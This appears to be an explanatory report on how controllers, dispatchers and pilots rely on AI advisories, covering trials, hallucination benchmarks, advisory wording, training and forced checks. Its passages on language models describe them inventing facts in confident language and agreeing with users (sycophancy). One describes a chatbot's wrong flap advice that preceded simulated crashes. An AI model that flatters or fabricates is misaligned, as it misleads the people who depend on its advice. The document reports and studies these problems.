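The American radar records suggest that en-route controllers can cope with many false alerts, probably because they have often seen the conflict before the alert. False alerts are likely to do more damage when people cannot see for themselves what is happening.

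### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

Emergency dispatchers have to recognise a cardiac arrest quickly from what a caller tells them, so that they can talk the caller through chest compressions while an ambulance is on its way. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether alerts from a machine-learning model would help.

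From September 2018 to the end of 2019, the model processed emergency calls in Copenhagen. Every second, it updated its estimate of the chance that the call involved a cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a threshold, a random-number program determined whether the dispatcher would see an alert. The main analysis covers 654 calls in which the patient had suffered a cardiac arrest.

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
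|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for resuscitation | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Yet the model found more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, flagging 85.0% of them across the 169,049 calls it processed, compared with the dispatchers' 77.5%. In the trial, its alert came about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. In 22 cases, the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest even though the screen showed a correct alert.

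False alerts are an obvious possible explanation. The model wrongly flagged only 2.6% of calls that were not cardiac arrests, but arrests were so rare that 82% of its alerts were false. Out of 10,000 calls, about 66 were arrests. The model flagged 56 of those and about 258 other calls. If arrests had been ten times as common, about 70% of the same model's alerts would have been correct.

Dispatchers who doubted an individual alert were therefore usually right, but following all the alerts might still have been the better policy. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that it would have led dispatchers to recognize 54 more arrests and send 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens. That is about 28 more ambulances for each additional arrest recognized, and a 2.7% increase in such dispatches overall. The increase is fairly small because nearly two thirds of the false alerts concerned calls that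 received the full emergency response anyway. Whether it is acceptable depends on how many ambulances a city can spare, but it seems defensible when a life may be at stake, so the dispatchers' behavior looks like under-reliance even though most of the alerts were wrong.

There may be other reasons why the alerts had so little effect. The model gave no explanation of its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher could not tell which of the caller's words had set off the alert. Blomberg and colleagues say in hindsight that they should have given dispatchers more training. The instructions also gave dispatchers only two options, which were to ignore the alert or to immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor. When the chance of a cardiac arrest is 18%, a natural middle course would be to ask the caller again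 whether the patient is breathing normally, which takes a few seconds.

The trial may also have missed a real benefit. Its designers wanted enough calls to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. The observed improvement of 2.6 points, if real, would mean over a quarter fewer missed arrests. The same dispatchers took calls with and without alerts, and they may have learned from the alerts to recognise arrests unaided, which would have reduced the difference between the two groups.

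The 90.5% is much higher than the dispatchers' overall rate of 77.5% because the trial included only arrests the model had flagged. Calls that were easy for the model were apparently easy for people too. An alert can help only when the software catches something the person would have missed, so a model that was less accurate overall but better on the calls that confuse dispatchers might save more lives.

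The trial can't separate these explanations, but later trials could. If false alerts were the main problem, dispatchers should heed fewer alerts over time. If the lack of explanation mattered more, an alert that displayed the caller's key words should do better from the start. Such trials are still scarce. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed the research more than five years after the Copenhagen results and still called for prospective, real-world evaluation before emergency services adopt such systems routinely.

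## How a language-model assistant should word its advice

The Copenhagen model could only raise an alert. A language-model assistant can state its advice, reasons and doubts in ordinary sentences and answer questions about them. But a controller has to read or hear those sentences before acting, and the quality of the writing is a poor guide to whether the advice is right.

### What fluent advice hides

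A colleague who is guessing usually hesitates or becomes vague, and a controller notices this without trying. Language models don't give this cue. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that models present invented content in the same fluent, often confident language as facts, sometimes with citations and a neat structure that make it look expert.

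The errors are also hard to predict. Controllers can learn that a conventional tool is weak on climbing aircraft, but a language model can handle a difficult problem and then fail at an easy step. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which one question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An AI teammate used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon instead of nitrogen with 93% confidence. A person who knew the method would seldom make that mistake, so experience with human advisers is little help in predicting a model's errors.

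Models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a plan is right, as is agreement from an assistant that imitates the controller. If 90% of a controller's plans are right, and the assistant confirms 98% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, its confirmation raises the chance that a plan is right from 90% to only 92%. A controller who wants a second opinion should ask "What would you do with these two?" rather than "Left turn for the northbound, yes?"

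### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, so it measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the correct answer. The figures below come from that test page and from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

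| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, but apparently often guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Its net score is 67. If that is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right.

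The firm blames part of the habit on grading. When it introduced the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that rewarding right answers without penalising wrong ones encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. It added that attempts that might fail can still be useful in other work, such as writing code. In a control room, an assistant can usefully try a dozen possible routes in a simulation before showing one to the controller, but it should never make up an aircraft's altitude.

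The 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is calculated only from questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it is not the error rate of an assistant built on that model. The test covers general knowledge, whereas a controller's assistant should work mostly from radar, flight plans and procedures supplied to it. The result also depends heavily on the test. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while OpenAI's own figure was 4.2% and then 2%, according to Fortune (2026).

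The guessing rate suggests how often an assistant might give wrong advice when it lacks information. Suppose it lacks a fact it needs for 2% of advisories. If it guesses wrongly in 59% of those cases, about 1.2% of all its advisories will be wrong for this reason, compared with less than 0.1% if it guesses wrongly in 4% of them. With the penalties used earlier, a careful check is worthwhile above an error rate of about 0.87%, so this difference alone could decide whether the controller should check routine advice. Nobody has shown that a model guesses as often in a control room as it does on a quiz, though, so a buyer would have to measure this by removing data from realistic cases, and should repeat the measurement for each version and effort setting.

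### Twenty-three pilots at Telluride

Arnold, Robertson and colleagues compared a talkative assistant with a terse one in simulated flights based on fatal accidents in *A Pilot Study*. Their 23 volunteer pilots flew a fully loaded small propeller aircraft from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, in 39°C heat, conditions that leave very little power for climbing.

Eleven of the pilots had a chatbot based on Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024. It could search the aircraft's manuals, instructional videos and airport information, and pilots could question it by voice or text. The others had LISA, a system that compared the state of the aircraft with reports of past accidents and issued short, unprompted warnings. It might warn against a dangerous runway, remind the pilot about the flaps, or call out falling airspeed.

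In the first flight, the engine was losing power, as shown by a tachometer reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. Pilots could pass only by rejecting the take-off. In the second flight, the engine worked, but pilots had to choose the safer runway, set the flaps correctly and climb above the mountains. They had two attempts.

| | With the chatbot | With LISA |
|---|---|---|
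| Rejected the take-off with a failing engine | 0% | 80% |
| Climbed above the mountains on the second flight | 36% | 100% |

Nine of the 11 pilots who had the chatbot didn't use it on the second flight, and many complained that it was long-winded. The other two asked it about flaps. The handbook for this aircraft called for flaps up in these conditions, but the chatbot recommended extending them slightly, which is right for most training aircraft. Both pilots crashed. The handbook was among the chatbot's documents, so giving the model the right source did not ensure that the model used it.

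The wrong answer also matched what most pilots already assumed. Arnold and colleagues believe it settled doubts that might otherwise have saved the two pilots who used the chatbot. This is plausible, and the flap setting certainly reduced the aircraft's performance. But five of the nine pilots who ignored the chatbot also crashed. If the chatbot had made no difference, there would still have been about a 38% chance that both users would be among the seven who crashed. The experiment shows how an invented answer can contribute to an accident, but not how many accidents such answers would add.

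LISA's advantage is too large to be luck, but its brevity was only one of several differences. It also drew on accidents like the ones being simulated, and it spoke without being asked. A pilot who hasn't noticed a weak engine won't ask a chatbot about it. No group flew without an assistant, so the study doesn't show how much either assistant changed the pilots' chances. Newer models would probably get the flap question right more often, but pilots would still have to ask them unless somebody connected the models to the instruments and had them give warnings.

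### Doubt expressed in words

Wording can change whether people accept an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

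Steyvers and colleagues found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A long answer full of general cautions could therefore leave a controller more confident than a short one, though the cautions were presumably meant to reduce confidence. In the same study, rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

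These participants could take their time. Doubts in words, like numerical scores, also help only if they appear more often on wrong advice.

In the trivia tournament, 23 experienced human players gave their own answer before seeing those of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. When the humans and an AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers worked little better than chance. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful, and players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when they had such explanations.

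Such details can also mislead. Gor and colleagues found that players were swayed by features, such as quotations, that were not the best predictors of a right answer. Agreement from an AI was more harmful. When one AI teammate repeated the players' wrong answer, the players failed to switch to the right one 64.5% of the time. The players could not look anything up, but a controller can compare "the eastbound is level at 35,000 feet" with the radar display, so a specific claim is much safer than a persuasive one.

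There is still little evidence on wording. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and concluded that researchers still need to compare how different ways of communicating uncertainty affect what people do under realistic stress. They also noted an experiment in which people's reliance on the AI fell less than their stated trust after it made errors. Designers should therefore judge a wording more by whether controllers catch more bad advice than by whether they report feeling more cautious.

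### Asking a chatbot or reading a display

Some information is better shown in a chart than described in words. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial managers either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts and filters, both using the same simulated factory data. The managers did three tasks, starting with a simple one (finding the day with the lowest energy consumption) and ending with one that required combining many pieces of information.

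| | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task: time, accuracy | 81 s, 93% | 118 s, 86% |
| Medium task: time, accuracy | 209 s, 87% | 181 s, 83% |
| Hard task: time, accuracy | 380 s, 47% | 339 s, 50% |

The chatbot was clearly faster on the easy task. On the other two it was slower, if anything, and neither interface was reliably more accurate overall. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the seven-point gap on the easy task is statistically significant.) These results make sense because one question can retrieve one fact, but someone comparing many facts in a chat has to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. A dashboard keeps all the facts in view.

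Managers reported a lower workload with the chatbot, but the difference shrank as the tasks became harder. On the hard task, the estimated workload was still lower with the chatbot, although its users were no faster and did no better. A control room might therefore choose badly between the two if it asked only which felt easier.

The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could first verify its output with another tool, which seems sensible. But verification takes time, and even the easy task took over a minute. In live control, the radar or grid display should show the comparison, and the assistant should state only the one or two things that the display doesn't show.

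### What developers ask of their models

Companies that make language models publish guidelines for how the models should behave. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to acknowledge uncertainty where it is relevant and to express neither more nor less confidence than they have. Anthropic also treats needless caveats as a fault and wants people's trust in AI to depend on whether it is warranted. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. It suggests that a model should mention uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does.

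When a controller has only 15 seconds, the assistant's caveats should be ones the controller can act on. "Weather not checked" is better than "This may not be accurate" because the controller then knows what to check, whereas the general warning gives them nothing to do differently.

The ranking is less useful when the controller has little time to check advice. A hedged right answer ranks second, but if the hedge takes ten seconds to read, the controller may run out of time or reject good advice. Giving no answer ranks above giving a wrong one, but a model can't determine with certainty beforehand whether its answer is right. Whether it should answer depends on the chance of being wrong and on how well the controller would do without help, and the ranking includes neither.

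Anthropic's aim of warranted trust also requires evidence that wording can't supply. A controller with 15 seconds can't judge whether an assistant deserves trust in general, so that judgement has to rest on the assistant's record and on earlier testing. The advisory can only add what is different about this case.

Both documents describe what the developers want, which is not always what their models do. OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a confident wrong one, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both still guess often. An organisation that buys an assistant shouldn't treat a published guideline as evidence of how the assistant behaves.

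### One advisory in three wordings

The following example is illustrative. The aircraft, the wordings and the timings are invented, and nobody has tested them on controllers.

Return to the two airliners on crossing tracks. The controller has been busy with other traffic, and only 15 seconds of the three-minute time budget remain. A 20-degree left turn by the northbound aircraft, call it Skylark 52, will still give about seven miles of separation. The assistant receives no weather data. It could give a bare instruction:

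> Turn Skylark 52 left 20 degrees.

Or it could give the kind of answer that many chatbots produce by default:

> On current radar and flight-plan data, Skylark 52 may lose separation with the eastbound aircraft in about three minutes. A left turn of about 20 degrees would probably resolve this, though other options, such as a change of level, could also work. I may be missing recent clearances, weather or other traffic, so you should verify this before acting on it.

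Or it could give the action, the one fact to check and the time left:

> Turn Skylark 52 left 20 degrees. Weather not checked: look left of its track. 15 seconds.

At four words a second, these take about 1.5, 18 and 4 seconds to read.

The long answer is useless here because the controller runs out of time before reaching the end. Every statement in it is reasonable, but it lists three things that might be missing without helping the controller choose between them. It also asks the controller to verify when there is no longer time to do so. If the turn goes wrong, there will be a record that the assistant told the controller to verify, which protects the vendor more than the passengers. A traffic planner with two hours could make good use of the same answer, especially its mention of other options.

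The bare instruction has the advantage of leaving 13.5 seconds for checking, enough to catch about 52% of errors on Lijo's curve. A controller who has been following the traffic may know exactly where to look. But the instruction doesn't include a prompt to check or mention that the assistant has no weather information.

The third wording leaves the controller 11 seconds to check the advice. Suppose that a four-second look to the left catches 90% of the errors caused by weather, and that a general check in the other seven seconds catches about 31% of the remaining errors. If weather causes half of all errors, the controller catches about 61% of errors, compared with 52% for the bare instruction.

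But if weather causes less than about a third of the errors, the third wording does worse, because it sends the controller to look in the wrong place. Naming one fact to check is a good idea only if the assistant's makers know which missing facts cause its errors. The calculation also favors the bare instruction by assuming that the controller uses every spare second to check. People in a hurry often stop searching early, as the luggage-screening experiments found, and a specific prompt might prevent that.

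The "15 seconds" in the third wording is out of date by the time the controller has read it, so it should be a countdown on the screen, and the advisory should disappear or change when the time is up. The weather prompt should appear only when weather could matter, or controllers will learn to skip it. A backup, such as a change of level if there is a storm to the left, would help a controller who finds the storm with five seconds left, but it would be another piece of unchecked advice.

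Reading the advisory aloud would make brevity even more important. At two and a half spoken words a second, the third wording takes over six seconds and the long one nearly half a minute, and a pilot may be calling on the radio during that time.

### When to give no recommendation

The confidence level below which an assistant stays quiet should depend on how well the controller would manage alone. The less time the controller has, the lower that level should be. Suppose an unaided controller chooses a bad plan 1% of the time with three minutes to think and 10% of the time with 15 seconds. If the controller would follow the assistant without checking, advice with a 5% chance of being wrong makes a bad plan more likely with three minutes and less likely with 15 seconds.

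When the controller has time to check, marking doubtful advice is often better than withholding it. In the earlier example of 100 advisories, the 20 marked "77%" included 4.6 wrong ones on average. Withholding those 20 would remove nearly all the errors, but it would also remove about 15 correct advisories. If a check takes 30 seconds and working out a plan from scratch takes a minute, the controller would spend 20 minutes on these cases instead of ten, and the controller's own plans might also be wrong.

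The assistant should decline to give advice when checking it wouldn't help. If the radar feed has frozen, the assistant and the controller's screen may be wrong in the same way, so looking at the display won't reveal the error. The assistant should also decline when the situation is unlike anything in its testing, because its confidence is then a poor guide to whether it is right. In either case it should briefly explain the problem and never make up a plausible figure.

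An assistant that withholds advice should say so and still report the danger, because controllers can take its silence to mean that there is no conflict. For example, it could say, "Skylark 52 and the eastbound, conflict in five minutes. No recommendation: radar data is old." It should do this as early as possible. Three minutes is enough time for a controller to make a plan, but a controller who waits for advice until the last 15 seconds has lost that time.

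An assistant on the ground should also stop recommending turns or climbs for an aircraft once TCAS has given the crew an order. The collision over Überlingen happened after a crew received two contradictory instructions, and a third would not have helped, however well it was worded. The assistant can stop in time only if it receives word of the order, which the controller in Zurich did not. If that information reaches the ground, the most useful advisory may be as short as "TCAS order active. Do not instruct."

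## Training, prompts and forced checks

Even a well-worded advisory helps only if the controller looks at the information it refers to. Employers can also try to change how controllers check advice by training them, prompting them, or designing the screen so that they must complete a step before accepting it. Training uses no time during live control, but a forced check may take more time than the controller has.

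### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

Letting people see an assistant fail seems to improve their checking much more than telling them it can fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants used the diagnostic aid in the simulated spacecraft. Those who had experienced failures during training later checked the aid more thoroughly, though still not completely.

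The companion experiment by Bahner and colleagues shows how narrow this lesson can be. All the students heard that the aid might fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults in training. The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It missed two more faults in that time and gave a false diagnosis at the end.

| | Only heard about failures | Also experienced missed faults |
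|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about three quarters | about three quarters |

The training taught students not to rely on the aid's silence, but they were just as likely to accept its wrong advice. An earlier experiment by the same group had the opposite result. Students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they didn't watch for problems more closely when the aid was silent. A controller who has practised only with missed conflicts may therefore still accept a bad turn suggested by an assistant. Training should include both missed conflicts and wrong advice.

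By the second missed fault, the students who had only heard about failures did nearly as well as the others, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first miss. The main benefit of the training may be that the first failure happens in a simulator instead of in live control.

It also takes up time during live work. The trained students opened almost five more readings a minute. If each took a second, that would be about 8% of their time, which a busy controller might need for other aircraft.

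Training can also lead controllers to trust the assistant too little. A trainee who sees it fail in two cases out of ten may expect the same rate in service, where it might fail once in a hundred. Instructors should say that the session contains more errors than usual. They should also include some odd-looking advice that turns out to be right, because trainees may otherwise learn to reject anything unfamiliar.

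It is unclear how long the effect lasts. The students took their test straight after training, whereas a controller may go months before seeing a serious error. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) found that drivers in a simulator trusted an automated car less after it failed, but their trust later recovered fully. They watched the road more during the failure and less again once it ended. The spacecraft students who experienced an early failure kept checking for longer, so the evidence is mixed, but it would be unwise to assume that the effect of one training session lasts for years.

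Professional experience alone does not ensure that people catch automation errors. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist displayed an instruction to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. A later study by Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not reported.

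### Accountability and a second pair of eyes

People may check more if they expect to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested this by telling people which part of their work they would have to account for. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, people accountable for accuracy or overall performance missed fewer unreported problems and followed wrong advice less often. Accountability for a separate tracking task did not help.

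If managers question controllers only about delays, controllers have a reason to focus on delays, perhaps at the expense of checking advice. Managers should hold controllers accountable for accuracy both when they accept advice and when they reject it. Any written explanation can wait until after the shift, since even a twenty-second note would use up the attention available for the advisory.

Holding controllers accountable doesn't give them more time to check advice, however. A controller with more advisories than they can check may respond to the threat of blame by rejecting good advice or neglecting other traffic.

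Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews were about as likely as individuals to make either error, so adding a second person may not help. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

A calculation shows how this could happen. On Lijo's curve, one person who checks for 30 seconds catches 80% of errors. Two people who each check independently for 30 seconds would catch 96%. But if each relies on the other and stops after 15 seconds, each catches about 55%, and together they catch 80%, the same as one person checking alone for 30 seconds. They would catch fewer if they both looked at the same obvious things.

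A crew might do better if its members divided the checks, with one looking at nearby traffic and the other at the weather and recent clearances. But the second person has to be free, and in British operations rooms the planner, who works with the controllers to coordinate aircraft moving between sectors, is likely to be busy when they are.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training can still help, because the students who experienced missed faults overlooked far fewer of them. But even those students accepted most of the wrong advice, so it is unsafe to rely on training alone.

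### Telling people to be careful

An assistant could also monitor the controller's trust and warn them when it seems too high or too low. Tatasciore and Loft (2025), in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, tried this with the uninhabited-vehicle task. When participants' trust was inappropriate, they received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make their use of the advice more accurate.

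One likely reason is that the message told people to check without telling them what to look for. Participants in these experiments usually have nothing else to do, so they may already have been checking as well as they could. The message also addressed their general level of trust, when they needed better resolution. In the same experiment, showing participants more of the system's reasoning did improve accuracy, which supports this explanation.

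The message would also be hard to obey in live control. A controller with 15 seconds left can't take their time, and reading the message would leave even less time to check the advice.

A more specific prompt worked better in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020). Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes, either by hand or with automatic inspection. The automation was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in a storm, when people inspecting by hand were right 86% of the time. An indicator always showed the automation's reliability. If participants kept choosing automatic inspection in the storm, some received a warning sign, a sound, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the words "This choice might not be a good idea."

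Without a prompt, participants inspected by hand in only 22% of cases during the storm, even though the indicator showed that reliability had fallen. With the written prompt, they did so in 63%. Their sensitivity to damaged road rose from 0.38 to 0.92 and their accuracy from 60% to 72%, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant.

The improvement is about what switching to the better method would produce. If people are right 86% of the time by hand and 50% of the time with the automation, doing 63% of inspections by hand should give about 73% accuracy, and doing 22% by hand should give about 58%. The prompt apparently didn't need to make anyone more perceptive, because it appeared when the automation was performing badly and people could switch to manual inspection with one click.

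The designers expected an inspection by hand to take 15 seconds and an automatic one to take ten. The written prompt changed the choice in only some cases, so it added about two seconds per inspection on average. That delay would be well worth it for a controller, but the software had exact information about when people were better than the automation, because the experimenters had decided this beforehand. A real assistant would have to estimate it, which it might do if a radar feed failed, but probably not if it was missing a clearance that the controller had given by voice. Of the 194 people who started, 78 were left out of the analysis because they flew off course and ran out of time, so the results describe the more capable participants.

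### Making the controller decide first

Prompts are easy to ignore, so some designers build in a step that the user can't skip, which they call cognitive forcing. The user may have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, or say why the AI might be wrong before accepting its advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to safety practices such as checklists and the "diagnostic time-out" in medicine. Earlier research found that such steps reduced over-reliance, but the most effective ones were often the ones people found most frustrating.

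*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that, in single decisions, forced checks reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forced check failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in that study, and they were particularly ineffective for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. People who are made to stop may still not think about the advice, or may lack the knowledge to judge it.

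Answering before seeing an AI's advice can help people under time pressure avoid accepting wrong advice. In the alien-medicine experiment, people who saw the advice first accepted more wrong recommendations when rushed. But in the face-matching experiment, where everyone answered first, most of the final mistakes came from people overruling a system that was better than they were. Committing to an answer may make people defend it against good advice as well as bad.

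Lack of time is the bigger problem for controllers. These illustrative figures compare four designs in an hour when a controller receives 90 advisories and has a total of 30 minutes free to check them.

| Before accepting, the controller must | Seconds per advisory | Minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Answer one factual question, such as whether there is traffic to the left | 4 | 6 |
| Wait until the "accept" button becomes active | 10 | 15 |
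| Answer several questions about the advice | 20 | 30 |
| Make their own plan | 60 | 90 |

Requiring a plan for every advisory is impossible. Requiring one only for the 18 climbs and descents, where the invented assistant is weakest, would take 18 minutes and leave time for 24 careful checks of level-flight advisories instead of 42. To catch as many errors overall as careful checking does, planning first would have to catch about 93% of the errors in climbs and descents, compared with 80% for a careful check. Planning first might reach that rate, but this would need to be tested.

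The delay also leaves less time to separate the aircraft. With the two airliners on crossing tracks, the controller could spend a minute planning at the start of the three minutes available, but not with 15 seconds left. A sensible design would show the conflict early and briefly hold back the solution so that the controller can think, but release it automatically before time runs short. The forced wait is harder to defend because the controller may not use it to check the advice.

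A single factual question is the most practical forced check if the controller can see the answer at a glance. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. The same probably applies to forced questions, because a hurried controller will be tempted to guess if answering takes as much work as making a new plan. The question should also change with the situation, or controllers will soon click "no traffic" without looking.

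### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues propose a more ambitious forced check called a reflection machine. It asks the operator why the system might have made a recommendation, what alternatives exist, and what the system may have overlooked, but gives no advice of its own. The aim is for operators to make the decision their own before they act.

They recognise that operators might learn to give routine answers, and suggest preventing this with unpredictable follow-up questions based on what the operator has said. This may well make rubber-stamping harder, but a dialogue that operators can't finish automatically almost by definition takes more than a few seconds. Reflection machines therefore suit flow planning much better than collision avoidance, though people in faster operations could use them when planning a mission or reviewing a shift.

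Their other proposal, the defeater, is a signal that gives the operator a reason to doubt the advice. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the information behind the advice, for example "Weather data is 20 minutes old." A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion, such as "The aircraft to the left has clearance to climb through 35,000 feet." Either takes only two or three seconds to read, so defeaters suit live control far better.

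Jovchevski and colleagues consider rebutting defeaters better than undercutting ones for countering automation bias because they contest the advice directly. This makes sense in medicine, where evidence can point to several diagnoses. In air traffic control, though, if the assistant has data showing that another aircraft is about to climb into the path of the turn, it should recommend something else. A rebutting defeater is therefore most useful when it comes from separate software with different data. An undercutting defeater can help even when nobody knows the right answer, because it shows the controller which part of the picture to check.

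Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that too many defeaters would overload operators or lead them to ignore the signals. Both tools are proposals, and nobody has shown that either one helps controllers catch wrong advice when they have little time to check it.

### Pilots who wanted trust settled beforehand

Prospective users may not want to judge an assistant during a crisis. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed three experienced pilots two mock-ups of an assistant for diverting a flight when a passenger has a heart attack. One ranked the airports and recommended the best. The other marked possible problems, such as a storm on the route or an unreliable helicopter service, and left the choice to the pilot.

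The pilots refused to work out during the emergency how far to trust the assistant and wanted its reliability guaranteed beforehand. One said that an assistant he had to worry about "occupies me more than taking the decision myself". When the researchers asked what the pilots would do if the top-ranked airport lay in a no-fly zone that the system had no information about, one answered that a system with so much influence must be able to recognise such things.

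No developer can guarantee that. But the pilots weren't asking to trust it blindly, and the two airline pilots said they always check. They cared more about where the information came from than how the algorithm used it, and one wanted links to the original sources. The researchers concluded that pilots seemed to prefer the mock-up that marked problems, which works much like a set of defeaters.

The pilots also wanted to use the assistant on ordinary flights. One had made only four or five diversions in twelve years, too few to learn how well a diversion tool works. With everyday use, pilots could learn the assistant's weaknesses and prepare a backup airport before they needed one, while they had time to check its advice.

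Only three pilots looked at the mock-ups, too few to represent the profession, and the researchers described their findings as preliminary, but the objection is reasonable. One pilot also pointed out that following a certified tool could help a pilot defend a decision in court. That could undo some of the benefit of accountability, because a pilot in doubt would have a legal reason to follow the advice.

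### Planted errors and review after the shift

To learn an assistant's weaknesses before an emergency, controllers need feedback that they don't get in live operations. Their organisation can provide it by planting a few wrong advisories and telling controllers afterwards which ones they missed. Airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans.

Planted errors have known answers, so they can be used to measure how well people check. If a controller catches 12 out of 20, their checks catch roughly 60% of such errors, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. This catch rate is *d* in the cost test, and controllers have no other good way to estimate it. But planted errors can't be used to measure how often the assistant is wrong, and they may be easier to spot than real ones.

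Planting a dangerous turn in live traffic would be indefensible, because a controller who missed it might radio it to a pilot before anyone could intervene. Planted errors belong in simulators or replays of recorded traffic. They could work in live operations only where software can block the action after the controller accepts it, and even then the controller would need enough time to deal with the real problem. Planted errors might also make a good assistant look unreliable. If the assistant gives 90 advisories an hour and 1% are wrong, planting one error an hour would more than double the error rate the controller sees, so controllers also need to know the real rate.

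Reviewing a random sample of advisories after the shift avoids these dangers. A reviewer with the full recordings can look for missing data, simulate what would have happened without the turn, and test advice that the controller rejected. Testing rejected advice is particularly useful for correcting under-trust.

Suppose that 20 controllers each contribute 15 randomly chosen advisories a week, and that reviewing one takes three minutes. The reviews would take 15 hours a week for the whole group and would not delay live control. If the reviewers find 15 errors among the 300 advisories, the error rate is probably between about 3% and 8%. The controllers in the earlier example would have estimated it at below 1%.

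The evidence for planted errors and routine review is indirect. Practice failures made students check more, and feedback helped students tell a good adviser from a bad one, but that feedback was immediate, not given at the end of a shift. There seems to be no published trial of either method with controllers who use an AI assistant. Review seems better to try first, because it helps measure the assistant's performance even if it doesn't change how controllers behave.

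### Keeping the skill to disagree

All these methods assume the controller can solve the problem without the assistant. That skill may fade if the assistant proposes every solution. A controller who rarely plans a turn will take longer to notice a bad one and struggle more when the assistant gives no recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues add that people who lose practice may also lose confidence in their judgement, which would make them less willing to disagree with the assistant even when they are right.

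Procter and Rouncefield report that British controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their validation, the approval to work a particular sector. They cite the rule as a sign of how much controllers' skills depend on practice, and warn that controllers could lose those skills if they mainly supervise an AI agent that runs the sector. They suggest rotating roles, keeping controllers in hands-on work, and training them in the agent's methods and limits.

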